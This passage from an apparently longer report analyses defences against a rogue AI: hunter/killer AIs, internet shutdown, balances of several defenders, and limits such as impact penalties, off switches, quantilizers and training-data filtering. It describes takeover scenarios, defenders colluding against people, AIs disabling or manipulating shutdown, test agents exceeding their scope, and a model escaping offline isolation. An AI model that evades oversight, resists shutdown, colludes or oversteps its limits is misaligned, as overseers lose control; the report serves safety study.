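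LawZero accepts that some jobs need an agent. It would put the agency in separate code that people can inspect, and have the Predictor check each action. People could then see the goal written down, which they can't do with today's agents. But the checks take time and computing power, so a rival without them might be faster.

### AI that hunts AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if prevention failed. He assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at responses that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and two kinds of AI tool.

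The first tool is "digital vermin", an idea that Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer compares this to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. The vermin wouldn't have to find or understand the rogue AI, but they would have to break into computers and adapt quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them.

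Vermin would be unusual limited defenders because they would have to modify themselves to work, which most designers of limited AI want to forbid. Copies that were hard to remove would also leave the most descendants, so people might struggle to get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he regards it as optional in a crisis where stopping the rogue AI comes first, because the rogue might find the switch and use it.

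The second tool, "hunter/killer AI", would follow the rogue AI from computer to computer and delete it. Vermeer lists three things it would need:

- enough hacking ability to enter the computers where the rogue AI is running;
- enough skill to defeat an opponent that adapts;
- human control, or goals that reliably match ours.

Vermeer thinks the first would be available, since somebody must already have built a rogue AI with that ability. The other two may be impossible to combine. If the hunter has to wait for permission or avoid certain methods, it may lose to an opponent with no such limits. If it is as independent as the rogue AI, people may lose control of it too. A guard could watch the hunter, but he thinks that might also hold it back too much. In this report's terms, the strength requirement may exceed the safety ceiling.

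Vermeer thinks an advantage in computing power might make up for this. A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from many scattered devices and fight their defences to keep it, while the government could give the hunter whole data centres. A hunter with a million chips would still be ten times as strong overall as a rogue AI with 10,000, even if the limits on the hunter made each of its chips a tenth as effective.

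That calculation assumes that strength grows in proportion to computing power. If a hundred times as many chips made the hunter only ten times as capable, the limits would cancel out the advantage. Some limits, such as waiting for a person's approval, would also cause delays that more chips couldn't shorten. Using the extra computing power to make each copy of the hunter smarter would bring it closer to the safety ceiling. Running more copies of the same hunter would be safer, if the job could be split among them.

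The advantage would disappear if the rogue AI were hiding in its own developer's data centre, as Karnofsky suggested it might. The owner could then cut the power if anyone noticed it in time.

### Hunting faster than the rogue AI spreads

A hunter also has to remove copies faster than the rogue AI makes new ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are a million copies. Each day they multiply, and then the hunter removes a fixed share of them.

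| Daily growth before removal | Share the hunter removes each day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies double | 40% | The number of copies grows by 20% a day |
| Copies double | 60% | About one copy is left after 62 days |
| Copies grow by 20% | 40% | About one copy is left after 42 days |

A weak hunter that would lose on its own can therefore win if something else slows the spread, which supports Vermeer's suggestion that governments combine several methods. However, the last copy matters most because it could start the spread again. The rogue AI might also learn from the hunter's early successes, and the hunter would then remove a smaller share of the copies.

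### Turning off the internet, or the electronics

Shutting down the internet would slow the spread, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The easiest method might be to disable the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in allied countries. Many networks keep their own copies for a while, so most name lookups would probably fail only after about a day. People would then find the internet very hard to use, but a clever AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

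Governments could also interfere with the system that routes data, though they would need to control nearly all the large network companies, many of them abroad. Physically cutting every connection would be impossible in the time available, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic but wouldn't stop all of it.

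Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it from each computer and organise that work without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would suffer in the meantime. The shutdown could also stop a hunter AI from reaching its target, because it needs the same connections. Vermeer suggests sending in the AI tools first and restricting the internet afterwards.

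The pulse is a worse option. The United States would explode nuclear weapons in space, creating bursts of energy that might destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how well it would work. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so a data centre might survive while the public power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer would consider a pulse only as a last resort.

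He judges the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options and less destructive to the systems people depend on. But he calls both tools highly speculative, and nobody has built either for this purpose. His paper is an early study of ideas, so the possible conflict between effectiveness and control is his untested judgement.

Vermeer concludes that existing methods probably can't reliably stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so it is essential to prevent one from spreading. He also wants governments to research better responses and agree on plans before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

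Planning could also allow the least drastic responses. If countries agreed in advance on who may disconnect a network or cut the power to a data centre, they could act locally within hours and might never need to release a hunter AI.

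## Several defenders that check one another

If people can't be sure that one strong defender will stay on their side, they could build several and have each watch the others. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people's good AI to stop any bad AI. Sam Altman made a similar argument when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, quotes his reasoning that humanity keeps its few villains in check because most people are good, and that many AIs could keep the few bad ones in check the same way.

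On this view, no single AI has to be perfectly safe. But the trustworthy AIs must together be stronger than any AI that goes wrong, and must oppose it.

### How much organisation a balance needs

LeCun's version needs the least planning, since it relies on most people having good AI and using it well. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people should also choose which technologies to speed up. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued for defensive acceleration, favouring protections that don't put anyone in charge of everyone else, such as cleaner indoor air and software that is harder to hack. Protections like these lower the strength requirement without adding another AI that people have to trust.

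Peterson and colleagues want many AIs under a system of checks and balances. They agree with Bostrom that a hard takeoff is more likely than a slow one and more dangerous, but they reject the usual response of giving the first superintelligence the right goals. They argue that if people can shape that AI at all, they could instead stop it from taking over and spread its abilities among many systems that serve different people. Nobody would then have to settle what humanity ultimately wants.

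Peterson and colleagues take the United States Constitution as their model. Its framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny, so they set parts of the government against one another and accepted that this would make it slower. Peterson and colleagues add that large companies and states are already superintelligent in a sense, and that civilisation has mostly survived them. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies and states are made of people and can't copy themselves overnight. Deliberate slowness is also a serious drawback in a hard takeoff.

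Turchin and colleagues describe the most organised version, a net of AI police. They compare it to an immune system, which has several ways to stop one cancerous cell from multiplying. The AIs would need to benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes. They would also need different goals, so that a mistake in one AI's goals wouldn't decide everyone's future. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether the net would last, end in war, or give way to the rule of a single AI.

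Starting such a system is risky too. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this problem for a "mutually-watching system of watchers", their term for a defence against weapons built from molecular machines. Every country would have to switch it on at the same moment. Whichever country was ready first could attack instead, and even peaceful countries might attack because they feared another was about to.

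### Why a handful may be better than one or thousands

If there is only one defender and it goes wrong, nothing else may be strong enough to stop it. With five equally strong defenders, the other four can oppose one that goes wrong. Having several defenders also means that no single government or company has to rule the world, so rivals have less reason to attack the project before it is finished.

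A very large number of strong AIs is also dangerous, because any one of them might attempt a takeover. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of trying, on its own or on its owner's orders. With five AIs, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 5%. With 100, it is 63%. A small group is also easier to inspect, and its owners can negotiate more easily. Five owners form ten pairs who have to trust each other, while 100 form 4,950.

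Turchin and colleagues also cite Bostrom's finding that having fewer teams in a race to build AI lowers the overall risk. They estimated in 2019 that there were roughly 100 AI teams, with about ten large companies doing most of the research. Keeping the number of defenders small would therefore require some of the same restrictions as a pause in AI development, such as control over who can buy large numbers of chips.

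A group of defenders, each under the safety ceiling, might also beat a rogue AI that none of them could stop alone. Grouping them works well for jobs they can split up, such as searching the world's software for flaws, but badly when the outcome depends on one good plan. For example, a hundred average chess players voting on every move would probably still lose to the world champion.

### Copying what a rogue AI would do

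*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines when having most of the world's resources would be enough to gain most of the influence over the future. In an argument by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could then form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry people should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

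This depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if the rogue AI has a way to make money, an aligned AI can use it too and give the money to its owners.

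If the assumption holds, a defender only has to be about as capable as the rogue and have more resources. Keeping up is a problem for limited defenders, because a defender barred from improving itself can't copy a rogue that gets ahead by improving itself.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment, in which people can build smart AI but can't make it work for them. Several others would matter even if the defenders were aligned:

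- People need food, air and safety from disease, so an AI that doesn't care about them can threaten to release a plague.
- A rogue AI can manipulate the people whose wishes the defenders follow.
- An AI with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy that threat.
- An AI that doesn't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't.
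- AIs with simple, explicit goals might find it easier than people do to agree on a compromise and work together.
- People spend most of their resources on living, while an AI might spend everything on gaining power.

If the AI devoted its whole 1% to influencing the future and people devoted a tenth of their 99%, the AI would account for about 9% of the total effort. That is about nine times its original share, but still a small minority.

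Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use for planning. He also notes that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, an option that strategy-stealing leaves out. AI police would use this option, which works against an AI that they can find and reach in time.

The researcher Wei Dai objected that an aligned AI would have to respect its users' mistakes, which would put it at a disadvantage against a rogue AI pursuing its own goals. People might also fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that users could give broad instructions, such as to gain influence that they can use later, and leave the details to the AI. That would make the AI more competitive, but such instructions are far broader than a single bounded task for a defender.

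### Slow takeovers and sudden attacks

Whether the majority can find a rogue AI in time depends on how the AI attacks. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025) describes two scenarios.

In the slow scenario, companies and governments come to rely on an AI that is hiding its real aims. It gains control of factories and robots, and attacks only when it is confident of winning. By then it might have biological weapons or a robot army, and it would try to disable the military command.

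In the other scenario, an AI that has barely left the laboratory attempts a "blitz". It may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It might shut down power grids, blackmail people or try to have someone make a known pathogen, hoping the chaos gives it time to gather resources. An AI that expected to win later would normally wait, but it might gamble if its developers were about to replace it, if it overestimated its chances, or if it wanted something smaller than control of the world.

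Against a slow takeover, a group of defenders has years to notice that something is wrong, although the rogue might be one of the defenders. A blitz is easier to notice, and the attacker is weaker, but the defenders have to be ready before it starts.

Barten and Martin also judge who has the advantage in six domains.

| Domain | Advantage at present | What defensive AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly with attackers | Faster detection, and vaccines that spread from person to person |
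| Computer networks | Moderately with attackers | Automatic repairs, and software with mathematical proofs of security |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps with attackers | Tools that check claims |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Advisers that warn people about manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better surveillance, faster responses and stronger infrastructure |
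| Economic power | Uncertain | Defensive AI in the business roles that a rogue would use to gain resources |

They call these judgements speculative, and no measurements support them. Barten also acknowledged that AI helped write parts of the study and contributed some of its ideas.

Their most important claim, which they call the "single domain theorem", is that if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker who wins there defeats the entire defence. For example, excellent cybersecurity won't save people from a plague that kills nearly everyone. The claim is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about which domains are enough. In their example, an AI escapes, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. That takes only a few steps, but defenders could interrupt any of them.

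### Defenders that have to obey the law

A rogue AI can break into any server and pay people with stolen money. Barten and Martin argue that an aligned defender can't do either, because the people who control it have to obey the law. They doubt that LeCun's good AI would always have permission to stop the bad one.

A defender's powers depend on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights to act elsewhere. An AI working for the police could do more, but only within one country and after somebody has broken a law. An army or a secret service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. Barten and Martin also consider an AI "sovereign" that takes over the functions of a state. It would have the most freedom, but it would be close to the standing guardian that the other defenders are supposed to make unnecessary.

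If a rogue AI rents a data centre abroad under a false name and pays its bills, a defender may have no legal way to shut the AI down until it does something worse. A developer whose AI has escaped will probably ask for help. Barten and Martin also warn that some owners may want their AI to take over, or may not believe that it could.

The law also helps defenders. They can openly use public money, data centres, police officers and the trust of the authorities, while a rogue AI has to hide or steal. Governments can also change the law to give defenders more freedom. Barten and Martin caution that looser rules could threaten people, and that voters might not accept them without understanding the danger from rogue AI. Legal limits help protect people from a defender that goes too far, so removing them would make the defender harder to trust.

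### An AI that hides and improves itself

Seth Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that a balance could fail even if every AI obeys its owner. He expects more and more people to get AIs that can improve themselves. Eventually, he expects, somebody will tell one to hide, build robot factories, make itself smarter and attack once it can win. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth.

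Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off at peace, but each has a reason to strike before somebody else does. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the most ruthless owner probably moves first. This is technically misuse, because the AI is following orders, but a rogue AI could adopt the same plan.

Adding defenders would delay a rogue AI only a little, just as a bigger head start does. Suppose one of ten equally capable AIs goes into hiding and doubles its capability every 30 days. If the other nine may not improve themselves, the hidden AI matches all of them combined after about 95 days. With 99 others, it takes about 200 days. If the others could improve just as quickly, the hidden AI would never catch up, but the defenders would no longer be limited in the same way.

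One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument, because if a villain could win by attacking first, a well-meaning group could also win with a pivotal act. Herd agreed that both would need the same abilities, but replied that a pivotal act could succeed and still be bloody, so decent owners might put it off until somebody worse had acted.

Another reply cited Drexler's idea of sharing the enormous wealth AI could create, so that AI owners would have less to gain from attacking. Herd thought this might keep the peace among a few AIs, but not after "teenagers and other malcontents" got them. A third commenter expected people to lose control more peacefully, by handing AIs more and more of the economy. AI police might not respond to that, because nobody would have attacked.

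The defenders could also search for hidden AIs. Herd suggests that a coalition of AIs might watch the whole world, perhaps with encryption that protects people's privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. Peterson and colleagues favour a similar network, which would show people information only when it met criteria they had agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, an early experiment by William Binney at the US National Security Agency. ThinThread kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

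After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world might survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. The precedent is nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. He now hopes that the first governments with such AIs will declare a moratorium and use their AIs to enforce it. Commenting on Barten and Martin's study, he also said that defences like the ones they propose are a stopgap that would last months to years, because they wouldn't hold against an AI with truly superhuman abilities to invent and plan. That may still be long enough to matter if people use the time well.

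### Why independence matters more than numbers

Barten and Martin recommend the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of defence has holes that the next layer covers. In their invented story, an AI passes its developer's safety tests and hides copies of itself in other companies' systems. Cybersecurity tools and a separate monitoring network detect the unusual activity, and a human crisis team shuts the AI down. The later layers work because they don't have the same blind spot as the original tests.

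Suppose that three independent layers protect each of the six domains, and that each layer fails 20% of the time. All three fail together only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. The chance that all six domains hold is then 0.992^6, or about 95%.

Now add a 5% chance that every defender has the same fatal flaw. The chance that all six domains hold falls to

0.95 × 0.953 ≈ 91%.

More layers help at first, but they can't fix a flaw that all of them share.

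| Layers in each domain | All six hold if there is no shared flaw | All six hold with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 25% |
| 2 | 78% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 94.8% |

Even with a thousand layers, the final column would not exceed 95%. A fourth layer is still worthwhile and improves the odds about as much as cutting the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 1%, but layers beyond the fourth add almost nothing.

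Partial dependence can do even more damage. Suppose each layer still fails 20% of the time on its own, but once one fails, each later layer has a 50% chance of failing too. All three layers then fail together 5% of the time, and the chance that all six domains hold drops to 74%. With only two layers that were fully independent, it would be 78%. Once there are at least a few defenders, their independence therefore matters more than their number.

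These percentages are for one attack. If ten rogue AIs each attacked once, three independent layers would have only about a 62% chance of stopping all ten, even without a shared flaw. Defenders and later attackers might both learn from each failed attack.

### What the defenders may have in common

Ethereum shows how a shared flaw can get past many checkers. Many computers run the same programs and compare the results, so one dishonest computer can't change them. But in 2016, as Peterson and colleagues recount, a thief exploited a bug in an investment program called the DAO and took $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The computers were all honestly running the same faulty program. The Ethereum community was able to undo the theft by agreeing to change the software, because people could still overrule the machines.

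Defensive AIs from different companies could have a similar problem. Developers train their models on much of the same text from the internet, with similar methods. If those methods tend to produce AI that hides its goals under certain conditions, five companies could each independently build an untrustworthy defender. The companies might also use the same safety tests, so an untrustworthy model that passed one company's tests would pass the others' too.

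Hardware is another weakness the defenders could share. Peterson and colleagues note that a mathematical proof that software is secure doesn't help if the chip contains a hidden trap door. They think American intelligence agencies have probably ordered chip makers to install some. Whether or not that is true, defenders from rival companies that used the same chips would share any such trap door.

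Turchin and colleagues mention that a developer could start many AIs at once, or launch a backup copy with slightly different goals if it lost control of the first. They consider this a last resort with unpredictable results. Copies would also be poor checks on one another, because they would share most of their training even if their goals differed.

A better set would include defenders that work in different ways. For example, a company could combine an ordinary AI agent with a predictor like LawZero's, simple software that blocks forbidden actions, and people who can cut the power. This mixture would cost more, and its builders would have to make several designs safe instead of one. Each additional AI could also go wrong in its own way, so a new defender is worth adding only if it catches enough that the others would miss.

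### Collusion

Defenders with different designs might still work together against people. Even AIs with quite different goals could all benefit from escaping human control. Karnofsky raised this objection to relying on a balance of power.

With five equally strong defenders, four can oppose one that goes rogue. If one of the four joins it, the majority shrinks to three against two, and if two join, the rogues outnumber the rest. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that at least two join is about 5%. But if all four had the same training and would make the same choice, there is a 10% chance that they all join, leaving people with no defenders.

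Christiano thinks people could cooperate with one another fairly well by dividing the gains, voting on how to use shared resources, or delegating decisions to institutions they trust. These methods help people keep up with a coalition of AIs, but they don't prevent one from forming.

OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026 even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, which suggests that keeping defenders separate is harder than it sounds. But those agents came from one developer and were working on the same kind of task, so their behaviour is much weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would conspire.

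Owners could make collusion harder by giving each defender access only to what it needs and rewarding it for reporting the others. Peterson and colleagues recommend combining such methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Owners could also stop the defenders from communicating privately. During a fast attack, though, the defenders would need to share warnings and coordinate within seconds. People couldn't read all those messages in time, so owners would have to choose between slowing the defence and letting the defenders communicate largely unsupervised.

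## Whether limits on a strong system can be specified and made to hold

Whether people build one defensive AI or several, they have to specify exactly what each one may do, and each has to stay within those limits while an opponent is trying to beat it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of giving an AI the right goals from the problem of designing it to avoid harmful side effects when those goals turn out to be slightly wrong. Most proposals for restricted goals address the second problem.

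### Tasks with an end

The simplest restricted goal is a task with an end, like Yudkowsky's example of putting two identical strawberries on a plate. People specify what the AI should achieve, where it may act, what it may use and when it must stop. "Remove this program from our 5,000 computers by Friday" sets most of these limits, unlike "Protect the world from rogue AI", which sets none.

A rogue AI can make the limits on a defender's task useless by moving outside them. If it has copied itself to a supplier's server, the defender can complete the task as written and leave the danger in place. The defender's owners could extend the task to the supplier, and then to the supplier's customers, but each extension takes time, and enough of them would turn the task back into protecting the world.

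People can also leave gaps in the bounds. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had AI agents attack simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. AISI also gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them what else they could or couldn't do with it. It later found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Most runs went as intended, and the missing instruction may be only part of the explanation, but professional testers left this gap even though they were writing bounds for a small, artificial network.

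### Penalties on side effects

Nobody can list everything an AI shouldn't do. An impact penalty tries to avoid the list by charging the AI for whatever it changes along the way:

score = value of the task − *λ* × impact,

where *λ* (lambda) is a number that sets how much side effects count. Suppose removing an intruder is worth 100 points and *λ* is 1. One plan deletes the intruder's files and has an impact of 5, so it scores 95. Another wipes the company's whole network, with an impact of 400, and scores −300. The AI chooses the careful plan even though nobody told it not to wipe the network.

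The penalty works badly for a defender because stopping a rogue AI is meant to have a large impact. If the only plan that works has an impact of 10,000, it scores −9,900, and the defender does nothing. The builders could lower *λ* to 0.005, so that the plan scores 50. But wiping a company's network would then lower the score by only 2 points, and the defender would do it to raise its chance of success by about two percentage points.

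They could instead exempt the effects they want, but they would then have to specify those effects. For example, if a copy of the rogue AI is running on a hospital's computers, somebody has to decide whether the exemption covers shutting those computers down.

Impact also has to be measured against a baseline. One option is the world as it would have been had the defender done nothing. During an attack, that is a world in which the rogue AI wins, so saving everyone counts as about the largest impact possible, and the defender could lower its penalty by stopping the rogue and then letting the damage happen anyway. Another option is the world before the attack. Saving everyone then counts as a small impact, but the defender also has a reason to stop people from changing the world themselves, for instance by building a factory or electing a new government.

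Despite these problems, a penalty could work well for a defender that repairs software in one company, where the right amount of change is small. It is much less suitable for the emergency Vermeer considered, in which a rogue AI has already spread around the world.

### An off switch that an enemy can press

Accepting shutdown may be the most valuable limit on an AI because it lets people correct every other mistake, but an AI won't automatically accept it. A defender might get 100 points for finishing its task and none if people switch it off. If there is a 5% chance that they will, its expected score is 95, and disabling the switch would raise that to 100, which gives it a reason to do so even if it has no fear of death.

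One remedy is to give the defender as many points for being shut down as it expects to earn by continuing, so that it gains nothing by resisting. The shutdown reward has to track those expectations closely. If shutdown is always worth 100 points and the task is going so badly that the defender expects only 40, it can gain 60 points by alarming people into switching it off.

Even with the right number, the defender is only indifferent to the switch, so it has no reason to repair a broken switch or to build one into any program it writes to help with its work. The builders would have to add the goal of keeping the switch working, and specify that goal correctly too.

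Another remedy is to make the defender uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an order to stop as evidence that it has made a mistake. This protects people only while the defender thinks they might know better, because a defender that was almost certain it was right would learn very little from the order.

The rogue AI might also use the switch, as Vermeer warned, by stealing the shutdown code or deceiving the person who holds it. If nine out of ten shutdown orders during an attack were forged, a defender that obeyed every order would lose, but one that judged each order by those odds would ignore them all, including the real ones.

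People can avoid part of this dilemma by keeping control of the defender's power supply, because the defender doesn't have to judge whether an order is real. That works for a defender running in a few guarded data centres, but it wouldn't work for Vermeer's hunter/killer AI once it had followed its target onto other people's computers.

### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

A slightly wrong goal does the most damage when an AI searches very hard for the best way to achieve it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example from Jessica Taylor's work of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. "Mild optimisation" means searching less hard. Taylor's version of it, published in 2016, is the quantilizer.

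A quantilizer starts with ordinary actions, such as those competent security engineers might take in a given situation, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by how well they seem to serve the goal and keeps the top fraction, *q*. It then picks one of those at random, weighted by their usual probabilities.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the formula. If an action's usual probability is *P*(*x*) and it clearly falls within the best fraction, the quantilizer chooses it with probability *P*(*x*)/*q*. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Therefore, even if every harmful action ranks near the top,

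expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from ordinary actions.

With *q* = 1%, the harm is at most 100 times the ordinary level. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000 per decision, and at most 10% over 1,000 decisions. A defender that made one decision every second would make 1,000 in 17 minutes. After 10,000 decisions, in less than three hours, the limit would reach 100% and no longer guarantee anything.

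The appeal of having an AI choose at random among mostly safe actions is that nobody has to check each one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that has one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very probably fine, while an AI that searched for an extreme apple might find the rotten one every time.

The calculation assumes that each disaster comes from a single decision. Suppose instead that a disaster takes three particular steps, each of which an engineer would take 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, an engineer would take all three one time in a million. But a quantilizer that chooses each step separately with *q* = 1% could raise the probability of each from 1% to 100%, making the disaster certain. Choosing the whole plan at once would limit the probability of disaster to one in 10,000, but the defender would then have to decide in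 advance how to respond to everything its opponent might do.

A quantilizer's actions may also be too ordinary to stop a rogue AI. With *q* = 1%, it performs roughly like a manager who collects 100 ordinary suggestions and uses the best, which is probably good enough to stop most criminals. But perhaps only one in a billion ordinary actions would stop a particular rogue AI, because the AI has prepared for everything an engineer would normally try. The quantilizer would choose that action at most one time in 10 million. To give it an even chance of choosing that action, the builders would need to set *q* to two in a billion. Expected harm could then be 500 million times that of ordinary actions, so the guarantee would be worthless against a one-in-a-million risk.

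It also isn't clear where a defender's ordinary actions would come from. Nobody has fought a superhuman AI, so there are no records of competent people doing it. The builders could have another AI generate the actions, but then the quantilizer would be only as trustworthy as that AI.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects optimising less as a general strategy because it would weaken all of an agent's planning and reduce performance too much. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan. In this "myopic" training, developers reward the agent only for results that come within a short period, so it has no incentive to learn an elaborate scheme that would succeed later. They can use a person's approval as a reward in place of later results. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the method stopped language models from cheating over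 several steps in programming tasks.

This might suit a defender that blocks intrusions one at a time. Against an AI that spends months quietly gaining control of factories, a defender would also need to make some long-term plans. The person giving approval would have to recognise good moves in a contest that no human has experienced.

### Leaving knowledge out

Since restricted goals can fail, builders might prefer a defender that lacks dangerous abilities. One way to build one is to remove a dangerous subject from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

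A language model first drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. In the two-stage version of the filter, over 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, using less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

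The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared them on questions about hazardous biology. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop noticeably.

In their most impressive result, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology. The models still resisted relearning it after up to 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can typically undo older safeguards within a few hundred.

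The filter had a weakness that matters more for a defender. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a short scientific summary, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary. An AI can therefore still use knowledge it never learned if it can look that knowledge up, and a defender will probably need internet access.

Still, filtering fits some defenders well. An AI that removes intruders from computers doesn't need to know how to make a virus more infectious, and if its goals went wrong, that gap in its knowledge would at least slow it down. The builders could also keep material on a dangerous subject in a library that people control and give the AI access only for a particular job, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for models that a company runs on its own servers.

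This experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger system would stay ignorant. A superhuman scientist might work out the missing biology from the chemistry that remained, and these models were small and not very good even before filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on the public biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They removed easily guessed questions from their own measurements, so the comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is still fair.

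### Making a model forget

Filtering requires training a new model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large one. Unlearning is meant to suppress a subject after training. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity.

Circuit breaking worked well as long as nobody changed the model again. Its advantage over filtering was that the model struggled to use hazardous information even when given the answer. But it quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text. This is a serious problem for a defensive AI, because its engineers would want to update it as the enemy changed tactics and could accidentally restore a forbidden ability. Filtered models didn't regain forbidden abilities in the same test.

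Using the two methods together gave the best results overall, but an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents could still get past every combination.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, so that they would be misinformed as well as ignorant. This added little protection beyond filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

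### Self-improvement, computing power and access

A defender that can't improve itself would be easier to keep below the safety ceiling. But the skills it would need to improve itself, such as programming, running experiments and fixing faults, also make it useful. OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement on its internal risk scale. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to reach that level. OpenAI sells it as a general model for professional work. Anyone who built a defender from such a model would have to rely on it to refuse to improve itself, or on other people to stop it.

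Owners can limit a defensive AI's computing power without its cooperation by giving it a fixed number of chips and counting them. But like Aguirre's caps, a fixed budget allows more as AI becomes more efficient. In one of AISI's hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra typically needed $429 of computation to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, needed $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A budget that just covered one break-in would now cover about two and a half. If the owners cut the budget to match, their opponent would still benefit from the same progress.

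Owners can also restrict access by keeping the defender offline or withholding passwords. Because the defender's job is to find flaws, these barriers have to be free of them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline. In September 2026, it exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. That delay was tolerable for a model that had only contacted a chatbot. In a hard takeoff where a rogue AI's capability doubled daily, it would become about 7% more capable in the same time.

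### Why the same skill repairs and attacks

Skill at finding software flaws is the ability that a defender against rogue AI most obviously needs, and builders can't filter it out.

To repair a security flaw, an AI reads the program, works out which input the programmer failed to expect, and tests whether that input breaks anything. An attacker would do the same, but then use the input to break in instead of writing a patch. The test that proves a flaw is real is often already most of an attack. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

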